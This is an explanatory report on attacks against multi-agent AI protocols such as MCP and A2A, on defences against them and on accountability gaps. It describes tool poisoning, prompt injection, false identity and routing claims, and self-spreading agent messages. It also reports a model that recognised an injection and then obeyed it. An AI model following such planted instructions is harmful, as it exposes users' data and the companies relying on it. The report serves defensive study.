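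The attacker stole no password, and the false answer contained no instruction. The study therefore covers false claims as well as prompt injection.

It has 975 such pairs of tasks across healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel, with 3 to 11 participants each. The two tasks in a pair differ only in one thing that an ordinary participant could control. A third of the pairs use A2A, a third use ANP, and the rest use the Bot Coordination Service (BCS), in which a central service routes messages between registered agents. Ant Group makes BCS and employs several of the researchers.

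All the agents in a run use the same model, either MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 or GPT-5.6 Terra. They can use tools and check what they receive. Two rates measure the spread:

```text
entry rate      = attacks that worked at their entry point / completed pairs
conversion rate = attacks that also changed the outcome / attacks that worked at entry
```

In the bank example, the attack succeeds at entry when the coordinator chooses the wrong service, and it converts when the payment agent accepts the new account.

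### Which attacks reached the outcome?

Averaged over all attacks, the entry rate was 98% to 100% on A2A, 87% to 92% on ANP and 72% to 91% on BCS, depending on the model. These are the conversion rates, again with the range across the three models:

| What the attacker falsifies | A2A | ANP | BCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who a participant is | 84.9–87.5% | 60.0–100% | 80.6–100% |
| What an agent can do | 80.7–83.3% | 92.0–100% | 86.8–100% |
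| Where messages go | 72.5–75.0% | 92.7–100% | 100% |
| What authority a message's content has | 88.9–91.7% | 7.1–19.4% | 47.5–98.7% |
| Whether old data still applies | 87.1–90.0% | 42.6–100% | 93.2–95.3% |

The row on message content is the closest to prompt injection. An attack of this class counts as successful at entry once the text arrives, so a high entry rate means little. Agents on ANP received the text in at least 89% of cases but seldom acted on it. Liu and colleagues suggest that later agents check the content because ANP proves who sent a message without giving its content any authority. That can't be the whole explanation, because A2A's signatures don't give content any authority either.

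Attacks on routing show the opposite pattern on ANP and BCS. Only 48% to 67% succeeded at entry, but those that did nearly always changed the outcome. A message sent to the wrong agent may never reach the agent that would have caught the problem.

The average conversion rate also varied by model, from 76.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 80.2% for MiniMax-M3 and 87.9% for GLM-5.2. Some agents wrote their own scripts to check a suspicious answer.

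The A2A figures don't seem to match the study's description of its runs. The study describes running each pair once, with 50 pairs for attacks on identity over A2A, so the share of completed pairs should be a multiple of 2%, but the paper reports 99.5%. The gaps between models are also almost the same in every A2A row, although samples this small usually vary more. The figures may include repeated runs that the paper doesn't describe. For MiniMax-M3 and GLM-5.2, the entry rates on ANP and BCS fit the stated number of pairs. The contrast between A2A and the other two protocols is therefore weaker evidence than the contrast between kinds of attack on ANP.

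Each model also judged the less clear outcomes of its own runs, so it could have repeated its agents' mistakes. All the outcomes were simulated.

The protocols' own logs were not enough to reliably identify which agent had caused the harm. A model that read only those logs scored 69.0% for BCS, 20.0% for A2A and 0% for ANP. When the researchers added records of which agent was chosen, what it received and what it did with it, the scores rose to between 92.6% and 100%.

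### How easy is the first step?

Earlier benchmarks mostly measured whether an attack worked at its entry point. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on connections between agents. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) and *MCP Security Bench* (MSB; Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on connections to tools.

| | A2ASecBench | MCPTox | MCP Security Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
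| Attacks | Six, from lookalike Agent Cards to floods of unfinished tasks | Instructions hidden in tool descriptions | 12 types, using tools' names, descriptions, parameters and results |
| Test system | The A2A project's sample agents | Tools from 45 real servers | Real tools, with 405 malicious variants |
| An attack succeeds if | Depends on the attack | The model writes the harmful call | The harm shows up in the test workspace |
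| Average success | 82% to 100% | 36.5% | 40.4% |

These rates are historical, because the models date from 2025 or earlier. They also aren't comparable, since a model can write a harmful call that never runs.

Five of the six attacks on A2A worked every time against a system built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but some were easy to count as successes. For example, an agent with hidden abilities counted as a successful attack if the system didn't notice them, even though A2A's opaque execution conceals such abilities. In the test with lookalike cards, models had to find one genuine card among eleven and failed about 82% of the time, compared with 91% for picking at random.

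Two of the attacks show how an honest agent can spread harm. In one, a user sends a dangerous link, and the host agent forwards it to a remote agent that opens it. In the other, a remote agent returns a document with a hidden script, and the host agent passes it to the user's browser. The host agent is not harmed in either case, so its developer has less reason to add a check.

In the tool benchmarks, more capable models were often easier to attack because they followed instructions better, including the attacker's. In MCPTox, turning on Qwen3's reasoning mode raised attackers' success rate by an average of 27.8 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but still in under 3% of cases.

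### What newer models changed

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, in 11 agent frameworks and through a direct connection to the model. 22.9% of the attacks succeeded, but the rate ranged from 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro to 0.4% for Claude Fable 5. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 of 530 tests, and the model explicitly refused in 223 (42%). Capable models are therefore no longer always the easiest to attack.

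The researchers also checked how much harm the successful attacks caused. In 64.9% of them, the evidence showed only a call to the attacker's tool. Another 23.0% contacted the attacker's server, and 12.1%, or about 3% of all tests, sent it secret data.

Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes described the malicious text as a prompt injection and then carried out its instruction anyway.

Results for other attacks are less encouraging. Birhan and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 25 types of attack, which succeeded 64.4% of the time on average. Some of these attacks redirect the connection, which no model can detect. But attacks through servers and tools succeeded 62.5% of the time, and 44.2% against Claude Opus 4.7. The two studies used different attacks and scoring, so a model with a low rate in one may not have a low rate in the other.

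*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which studies tools that web pages offer to agents, found a similar split. Of five attacks that relied on a tool's wording, three worked 13 to 18 percentage points less often on newer models and two didn't change. Attacks that needed only the malicious tool's presence still worked at least 94% of the time on average. Better models can learn to detect suspicious wording, but a false tool with an ordinary description has few signs of an attack.

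### Messages that copy themselves

The studies so far follow an attack through one task, but a message can spread much further if it persuades each agent to pass it on.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures this spread in hops. An agent that catches the message from the original source is at hop 1, one that catches it from that agent is at hop 2, and so on. The study separates agents that have kept only the attacker's goal from those that have also kept enough of the message to infect others.

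*Mind Viruses* (2026) gives a condition for runaway growth. If an infected agent meets *k* others and passes the message to each with probability *p*, it infects *kp* of them on average. The number of infected agents grows when *kp* is above 1. In one example, *p* was about 16% at hop 3, so growth would need at least seven contacts per agent. At the same probability, a supplier's agent that deals with 50 customers would infect about eight of them.

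This assumes that the probability stays the same at later hops, and that all 50 customers' agents are as easy to infect as the ones in the experiment. Those agents talked in pairs and kept notes in files between sessions. An agent that starts each job with an empty memory can't carry the message from one customer to the next.

Companies would also find such a chain hard to trace because, as Reid and colleagues point out, they can't see the path an infection took through other organisations' agents. An infected agent may also reword the message, so a filter that catches the original could miss the new version.

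### What defences cost

MCP and A2A leave most of the defence to developers. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July revision of MCP left developers with even more of it. Research on defences lags behind research on attacks. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 44 security evaluations of multi-agent systems and found that 42 tested an attack or failure, but only 16 of those also tested a defence.

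These are some measured results:

| Defence | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that scan tool descriptions (Shaikh and Montaruli) | Blocked 20 of 45 attack scenarios | Blocked 9 of 125 harmless descriptions |
| A model trained to detect risky tool use (Zhang and colleagues) | Attack success fell from 40.4% to 28.7% | Task completion fell from 56.5% to 48.9% |
| A separate model that scans requests, descriptions and results (Birhan and colleagues) | Attack success fell by about half on eight attack types | A model call for every item scanned |
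| Checks when agents hand over work (Liu and colleagues) | Entry rate fell from 86.1% to 53.8%, conversion from 65.5% to 31.2% | Completed pairs fell from 99.8% to 95.1% |

An average can hide a bad trade. For GPT-5, the trained detector lowered attack success by only 4 points but task completion by 14.

**Isolating untrusted text.** Like SECCARD's judge, the scanning model in the table has no tools, so it can't carry out malicious instructions in the text it scans. But it reads a tool's result only after the call, when any damage on the server is already done, and it doesn't rescan a description that changes later. General-purpose filters did worse between agents. With NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails in place, hidden scripts still got through in at least 91% of Li and colleagues' tests, though dangerous links succeeded only 23% to 48% of the time.

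The defence that Liu and colleagues tested checks what an agent is about to do with a message, as well as who sent it. For example, an agent can be allowed to keep a result as data but not to use it to authorise a payment. That restriction stays with the result when another agent receives it. In the bank example, the check would compare the chosen service with the one responsible for vendor records.

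The test covered only finance tasks with MiniMax-M3. The 4.7-point drop in completed pairs may understate the disruption, because a pair counts as complete even if its answer is wrong. On BCS, checks on agents' abilities reduced the share of completed pairs to 76.7%. The researchers didn't measure how much extra time or computation was needed.

**Narrow permissions** limit the damage when an attack gets through. A stock-checking agent that can only read the database can't reserve chairs for an attacker. In tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against the framework AG2, compared with 23% to 26% for most frameworks, because AG2 happened to restrict what its agents could execute. But narrow permissions may also make legitimate jobs fail. Zhang and colleagues found that blocking a tool's request for unnecessary information could leave the call without an argument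 it needed.

How well human approval works depends on what the person sees. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, in which a poisoned tool description caused an agent to misuse a WhatsApp tool that the user had already approved. Approving the tool once would not have helped. Asking the user to approve each message, with the recipient shown, might have helped, but people tend to stop reading prompts that appear all day. The supplier could ask for approval only when an agent changes a bank account or sends data to a new address. Measurements of how long such approvals take, or how many attacks people catch, are hard to find.

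### A breach at a web host

Most public accounts of attacks through agents are demonstrations, such as Tenet Security's June 2026 work on coding agents, reported in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026). Attempts seem to be rising. SmarterArticles cites figures from the security company Check Point, whose detections of injected instructions rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. These figures measure attempts rather than successful attacks, and better detection may explain part of the rise.

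Mittwald, a German web host, had a confirmed breach of its deployed MCP server. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the company's own report. Customers could connect an AI assistant to the server and have it run their hosting. An attacker used a flaw in the server to obtain these customers' session tokens, which stand in for a login, and broke into 56 projects without needing passwords. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI tools, but its only evidence is the timing of entries in its logs.

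The harm spread through a server that many customers shared rather than from one agent to the next. A model that refused every injected instruction would not have prevented it, because an attacker can use a stolen token without going through a model. David recommends tokens with narrow permissions, which could have limited the attacker's actions in each account.

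## Who is accountable when agents from several organisations act together?

The chairs can arrive late even if nobody attacked either company. Suppose the supplier's agent quotes delivery by 12 January 2027, the purchasing agent places the order, and the buyer arranges to have its old chairs removed on the 13th. On 8 January the supplier learns that its haulier has no free lorry until the 26th. The buyer wants to know who made the promise, who allowed it, and whether anyone can undo the deal.

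### What the records show

The buyer's copy of the A2A exchange contains the quote and its date, but not how the supplier's agent arrived at that date. The supplier's logs of MCP calls might show that the agent checked the stock server and never contacted the haulier. MCP doesn't require either side to keep such logs.

Each company can also edit its own copy, and neither TLS nor an A2A artifact leaves a signature that would let an outsider detect the change later. If the supplier's copy of the quote gives 26 January, a court would have two text files with different dates.

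The records contain even less evidence of who authorised the promise. The buyer's access token identifies only the buyer's account, and the supplier's Agent Card has no standard field for how much the agent may promise on the supplier's behalf.

If the supplier's agent uses an employee's login, even the supplier may be unable to tell whether the agent or the employee acted. In its March reply to the US standards agency NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) compared this to giving someone else your password, because every log then records the agent's actions as the employee's. Its members reported that private equity firms had deployed AI assistants this way. NIST recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them.

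The promise is also awkward to reverse. A finished A2A task can't restart, and the client starts every exchange, so the supplier's agent has no A2A message for withdrawing a finished quote. It would have to act as a client and contact an agent that the buyer runs as a server, or an employee would have to phone the buyer. The supplier could release the reserved chairs with another MCP call, but that would undo only the reservation. Whether the quote binds the supplier, and what the buyer can claim, depends on their contract and the law that applies to it.

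### Six functions that the protocols lack

In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (June 2026), Kang and Diponegoro looked for rules that would let a group of agents make decisions together. They drew six functions from organisational theory, research on multi-agent systems and standards for companies. They read the specifications of MCP, A2A, IBM's ACP, ANP and ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

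A protocol supports a function if its specification defines everything the function needs, and partly supports it if the specification covers some of it. Anything that developers could build on top doesn't count. No protocol fully supports any of the six:

| Function | What the specification would have to define | Partial support |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | How participants join, leave and get roles | A2A, ACP, ERC-8004 |
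| Deliberation | How agents challenge a claim and reply | ACP |
| Voting | How a group combines its members' positions | None |
| Dissent | How minority views stay in the record | None |
| Human escalation | When and how a decision goes to a person | None |
| Audit | A tamper-evident log for reconstructing a decision | MCP, ERC-8004 |

With two points for full support and one for partial support, the highest score is 2 out of 12.

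Some of these marks rest on doubtful descriptions. ACP, IBM's protocol, had merged into A2A ten months earlier. Kang and Diponegoro credit ACP with negotiation messages such as "propose" and "counter", but it used general messages, so the only mark for deliberation is probably wrong. MCP's mark for audit relies partly on sessions, which the July revision removed a month later. The paper calls the version it studied "MCP v1.1", although MCP identifies its versions by date.

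The marks for human escalation seem too strict. An MCP server can ask a person for approval during a call, and an A2A task can wait in `AUTH_REQUIRED`. Kang and Diponegoro dismiss MCP's feature as a request for user input because the protocol has no rule for when a decision must go to a person. But their own definition of partial support should cover a mechanism without such a rule. These corrections would change several marks but would not give any protocol full support.

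For the chairs, a rule for escalation might look like this, adapted from the paper's examples:

```text
ESCALATE   quote-1
TRIGGER    order value above 10,000 EUR
ROUTE_TO   sales manager
```

A2A could carry this text today, but another company's agent would have no standard rule for interpreting or enforcing it. Developers could define such a rule as an A2A extension. Of the four official example extensions, Traceability comes closest to helping with audit. It links messages with a shared ID but doesn't make the log tamper-evident.

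Kang and Diponegoro found no proposed extension for any of the six functions and conclude that a layer is missing above the current protocols. Low demand could also explain the lack of proposals. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected several agents. The six functions also suit a committee better than a sale, because the buyer and supplier don't need to vote and none of the functions covers compensation for late chairs.

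### Should the protocols stay thin?

One reply is that a protocol should carry messages and leave rules about responsibility to extensions, contracts and law. Companies already write contracts with deadlines and penalties for late delivery, and a single cancellation rule for all of A2A would not suit every trade.

Engineers raised similar doubts in July 2026 at a meeting held by the internet standards body IETF to discuss a possible working group on agent communication. According to the draft minutes, *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), Mark Nottingham asked why the protocol should manage an interaction's context when the programs at each end could do it. Richard Barnes thought the problem looked like one for applications.

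Kang and Diponegoro cite an experiment in which explicit rules and sanctions lowered collusion between agents from 50% to 5.6%. This suggests that rules backed by sanctions can reduce collusion, but not that they have to be part of the protocol.

Leaving everything to contracts is difficult because resolving a contract dispute takes evidence. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, point out that A2A's opaque execution makes it harder to assign liability. They expect companies to need fuller audit trails than A2A guarantees. If each pair of companies designs its own audit trail, they will be back to the pair-by-pair work that a shared protocol is meant to remove.

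Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out at the IETF meeting that an audit has to identify who was responsible for an agent, but may take place long after the agent's credentials have expired and its sessions have ended. Another participant, Thomas Hardjono, asked whether the work would cover ownership for the purpose of legal liability, and said the American Bar Association was interested.

A sensible division would be for the protocol to carry a lasting identifier for the responsible company and a signature on each commitment, and for the contract to set the penalty for breaking one. Software could then check signatures the same way for every supplier, even if the penalties differed.

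### One owner, a shared agreement or neither

Reid and colleagues divide systems of agents by how much common governance their owners share. Here is how a wrong delivery date would differ between their three tiers:

| Tier | Example | After a wrong delivery date |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | The supplier's sales agent and warehouse agent | The supplier can inspect and change both |
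| Several organisations share a framework | A buyer and supplier with a standing contract, or two users of a marketplace | The framework's dispute process applies |
| No common framework | A buyer that found the supplier through its Agent Card | The buyer relies on general law, if it can identify the company |

A company can misjudge its own tier by overlooking its customers' agents. For example, a furniture shop may think it controls every agent in its customer service system even though a customer has sent their own agent to ask questions.

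In the second tier, a company can no longer undo an action on its own once another company has relied on it. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer that lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, an employee notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer can't cancel the deal on its own and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

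They propose several controls for such cases. Applied to the chairs, these could be:

| Control | In the chair order | Who must adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of important actions | A sales manager confirms dates for orders above €10,000 | The supplier |
| Shared vocabulary | "Delivery" means arrival at the buyer's address | Both |
| Acknowledgement of terms | Both agents restate the quantity, price and date before they commit | Both |
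| Clearance period | Either company can withdraw for 24 hours | Both |
| Shared log with signed entries | Each company signs the record of its own agent's actions | Both |
| Dispute clause | The contract names an arbitrator and the evidence that counts | Both |

Most of these measures wouldn't have prevented the late delivery. Both agents could have restated 12 January correctly without knowing about the lorry, and the clearance period would have ended long before 8 January. A sales manager could have prevented it by calling the haulier, but would probably have approved a plausible date without checking.

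The signed log would help most afterwards. Reid and colleagues note that a signature proves only that the company committed to that version of events, not that the action took place. This stops the supplier from later changing the promised date. If the haulier also signs its entries, the log can show whether it ever confirmed a lorry, although A2A itself does not preserve the identity of the original requester along such a chain.

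Some harms can't be blamed on a single agent. Pricing agents from competing sellers may each learn that cutting prices only starts a price war, and prices then rise without any agreement. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins in markets with two or three stations rose by about 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms didn't use language models. Such sellers exchange no messages that could be logged, and they have little reason to look for the problem because they benefit from the higher prices. Reid and colleagues therefore want the marketplace to monitor prices across all sellers and suspend agents when it detects a suspicious pattern.

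They present these controls as options and don't measure how well any of them works. There are few cases to learn from so far. For example, agents from the company Pactum negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. Companies also can't easily test their agents together before a dispute arises.

### A signed record of consent

Accountability is more developed for payments, because a bank needs proof that a customer agreed to a purchase. *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* describes AP2 as an open extension for A2A and MCP. AP2 uses mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may buy and pay for.

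An employee could watch the purchase and sign the final order. If the purchasing agent is to buy on its own, the process in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* would be:

1. The employee approves a set of limits on a trusted surface, a screen controlled by ordinary software with no language model. This produces two open mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment.
2. The supplier sends the purchasing agent a signed checkout, which lists what it is selling and on what terms.
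3. The agent signs two closed mandates, which contain a hash of that checkout.
4. The company's payment provider checks the payment against the employee's limits and releases a payment credential.
5. The supplier checks the goods against the limits, and its payment processor takes the payment. Both return receipts.

Simplified, the signed records would contain:

```text
Open mandates, approved by the employee
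    goods      200 oak chairs, delivered by 15 January 2027
    payment    at most €18,000
    agent      public key of the purchasing agent

Checkout, signed by the supplier
    200 oak chairs, €17,000, delivered by 12 January 2027

Closed mandates, signed by the purchasing agent
    hash of the supplier's checkout
```

The supplier doesn't need to see the €18,000 limit, because the payment provider checks it. AP2 lets developers define other kinds of limit, such as a delivery date, if they specify how software should check them. The checks must run in ordinary code rather than in a language model, so a persuasive message can't bypass them.

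Over A2A alone, the order is an unsigned message from an account. With AP2, the supplier can show what the buyer approved. The buyer has evidence too, because the supplier signed the checkout. If the checkout includes the delivery date, the supplier can't later claim to have promised the 26th.

AP2 protects the buyer's consent better than the supplier's promise. It requires a trusted surface for the buyer's approval but no similar approval from the supplier's sales manager, so an agent could still sign a date without having asked the haulier. An approved agent provider may also sign for the buyer instead of the employee, in which case the record shows only that the provider vouched for the employee's consent.

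A shopping agent could also reuse an open mandate, for example to buy 200 chairs from each of two suppliers. The AP2 specification forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection receipt. But this rule depends on the shopping agent's compliance, and AP2 treats that agent as a possible attacker. The two suppliers might not notice the reuse, though a payment provider that handled both purchases could.

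AP2 does not specify how to resolve disputes, how long to keep records or how one shopping agent delegates a mandate to another. PayPal describes mandates as sufficient evidence for disputes, but it is a payment company that supports the protocol, and it was describing an earlier version. That version had separate mandates for the user's intention, the basket and the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

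Other payment protocols record less about consent. *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (Vaziry, Rodriguez Garzon and Küpper, 2025) added x402 to A2A because A2A had no way to pay an agent for its work. Under x402, a server answers a request with HTTP status 402, "Payment Required", and states its price. The client repeats the request with a signed cryptocurrency payment attached, and the server settles the payment on a blockchain. This could suit a fee of one cent per stock check. The signed payment proves that someone with the right key paid, but not that an employee approved the purchase.

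### Who writes the rules?

The AAIF hosts both MCP and A2A, so changes to how either protocol handles responsibility would probably go through its projects. A participant at the IETF meeting said that the AAIF was also working on a shared set of terms.

The IETF is at an earlier stage. The July meeting took non-binding votes, including these:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
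| Is the IETF the right place for this work? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should it form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Participants wanted a working group but not the proposed scope, which the chairs sent back to the mailing list for revision. More than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as offered to implement the result. One participant asked why MCP and A2A developers would rebuild their protocols on a new IETF layer when both protocols already manage context.

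Other IETF groups work on narrower problems. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, describes one that is developing cryptographic authentication for automated programs that visit websites. She found that the IETF and the web standards body W3C directly duplicate each other's work less than the similar names of their groups might suggest.

NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. It supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). In a February concept paper, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked companies how to identify agents and what support they saw for MCP. NIST then published a series of posts on agent identity. The second, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management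 Systems* (2026), appeared on 27 October.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, is the US government's newest guidance on agent incidents. It sets out ten voluntary practices, including keeping evidence, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government, and is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It concerns agents that break their operator's controls without instructions to do so, so it does not cover an agent that promises an impossible date while acting within its permissions.

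### Neutral hosts and large members

The Agentic AI Foundation argues that neutral hosting protects developers from one vendor's product decisions, and that without it A2A's partners, many of them direct competitors, would not stay together. The first point is convincing, because Google can no longer decide A2A's future alone. Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, add that compatibility depends on lasting procedures for versions, testing and changes.

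A large company can still have more influence than others over a neutrally hosted standard, because it can also shape the standard through its products. Huawei, for example, has made A2A the protocol between its assistant Celia and the agents inside apps on its HarmonyOS platform. Developers who want their apps to work with Celia have to follow Huawei's choices, including any extensions it requires.

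The IETF has the same imbalance in who brings proposals. The July plan's presenters worked for Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba. But attendees rejected the plan's scope by more than three to one, so an open process can at least slow large companies down. The AAIF could make its balance easier to judge by publishing who proposes, writes and approves each change to its protocols.

That information would matter most for rules about liability. Companies that sell agents might have to pay when those agents make bad promises, so they have little reason to propose a protocol that makes blame easier to prove. A furniture buyer would benefit from such a protocol, but is unlikely to pay an engineer to spend months in standards meetings.
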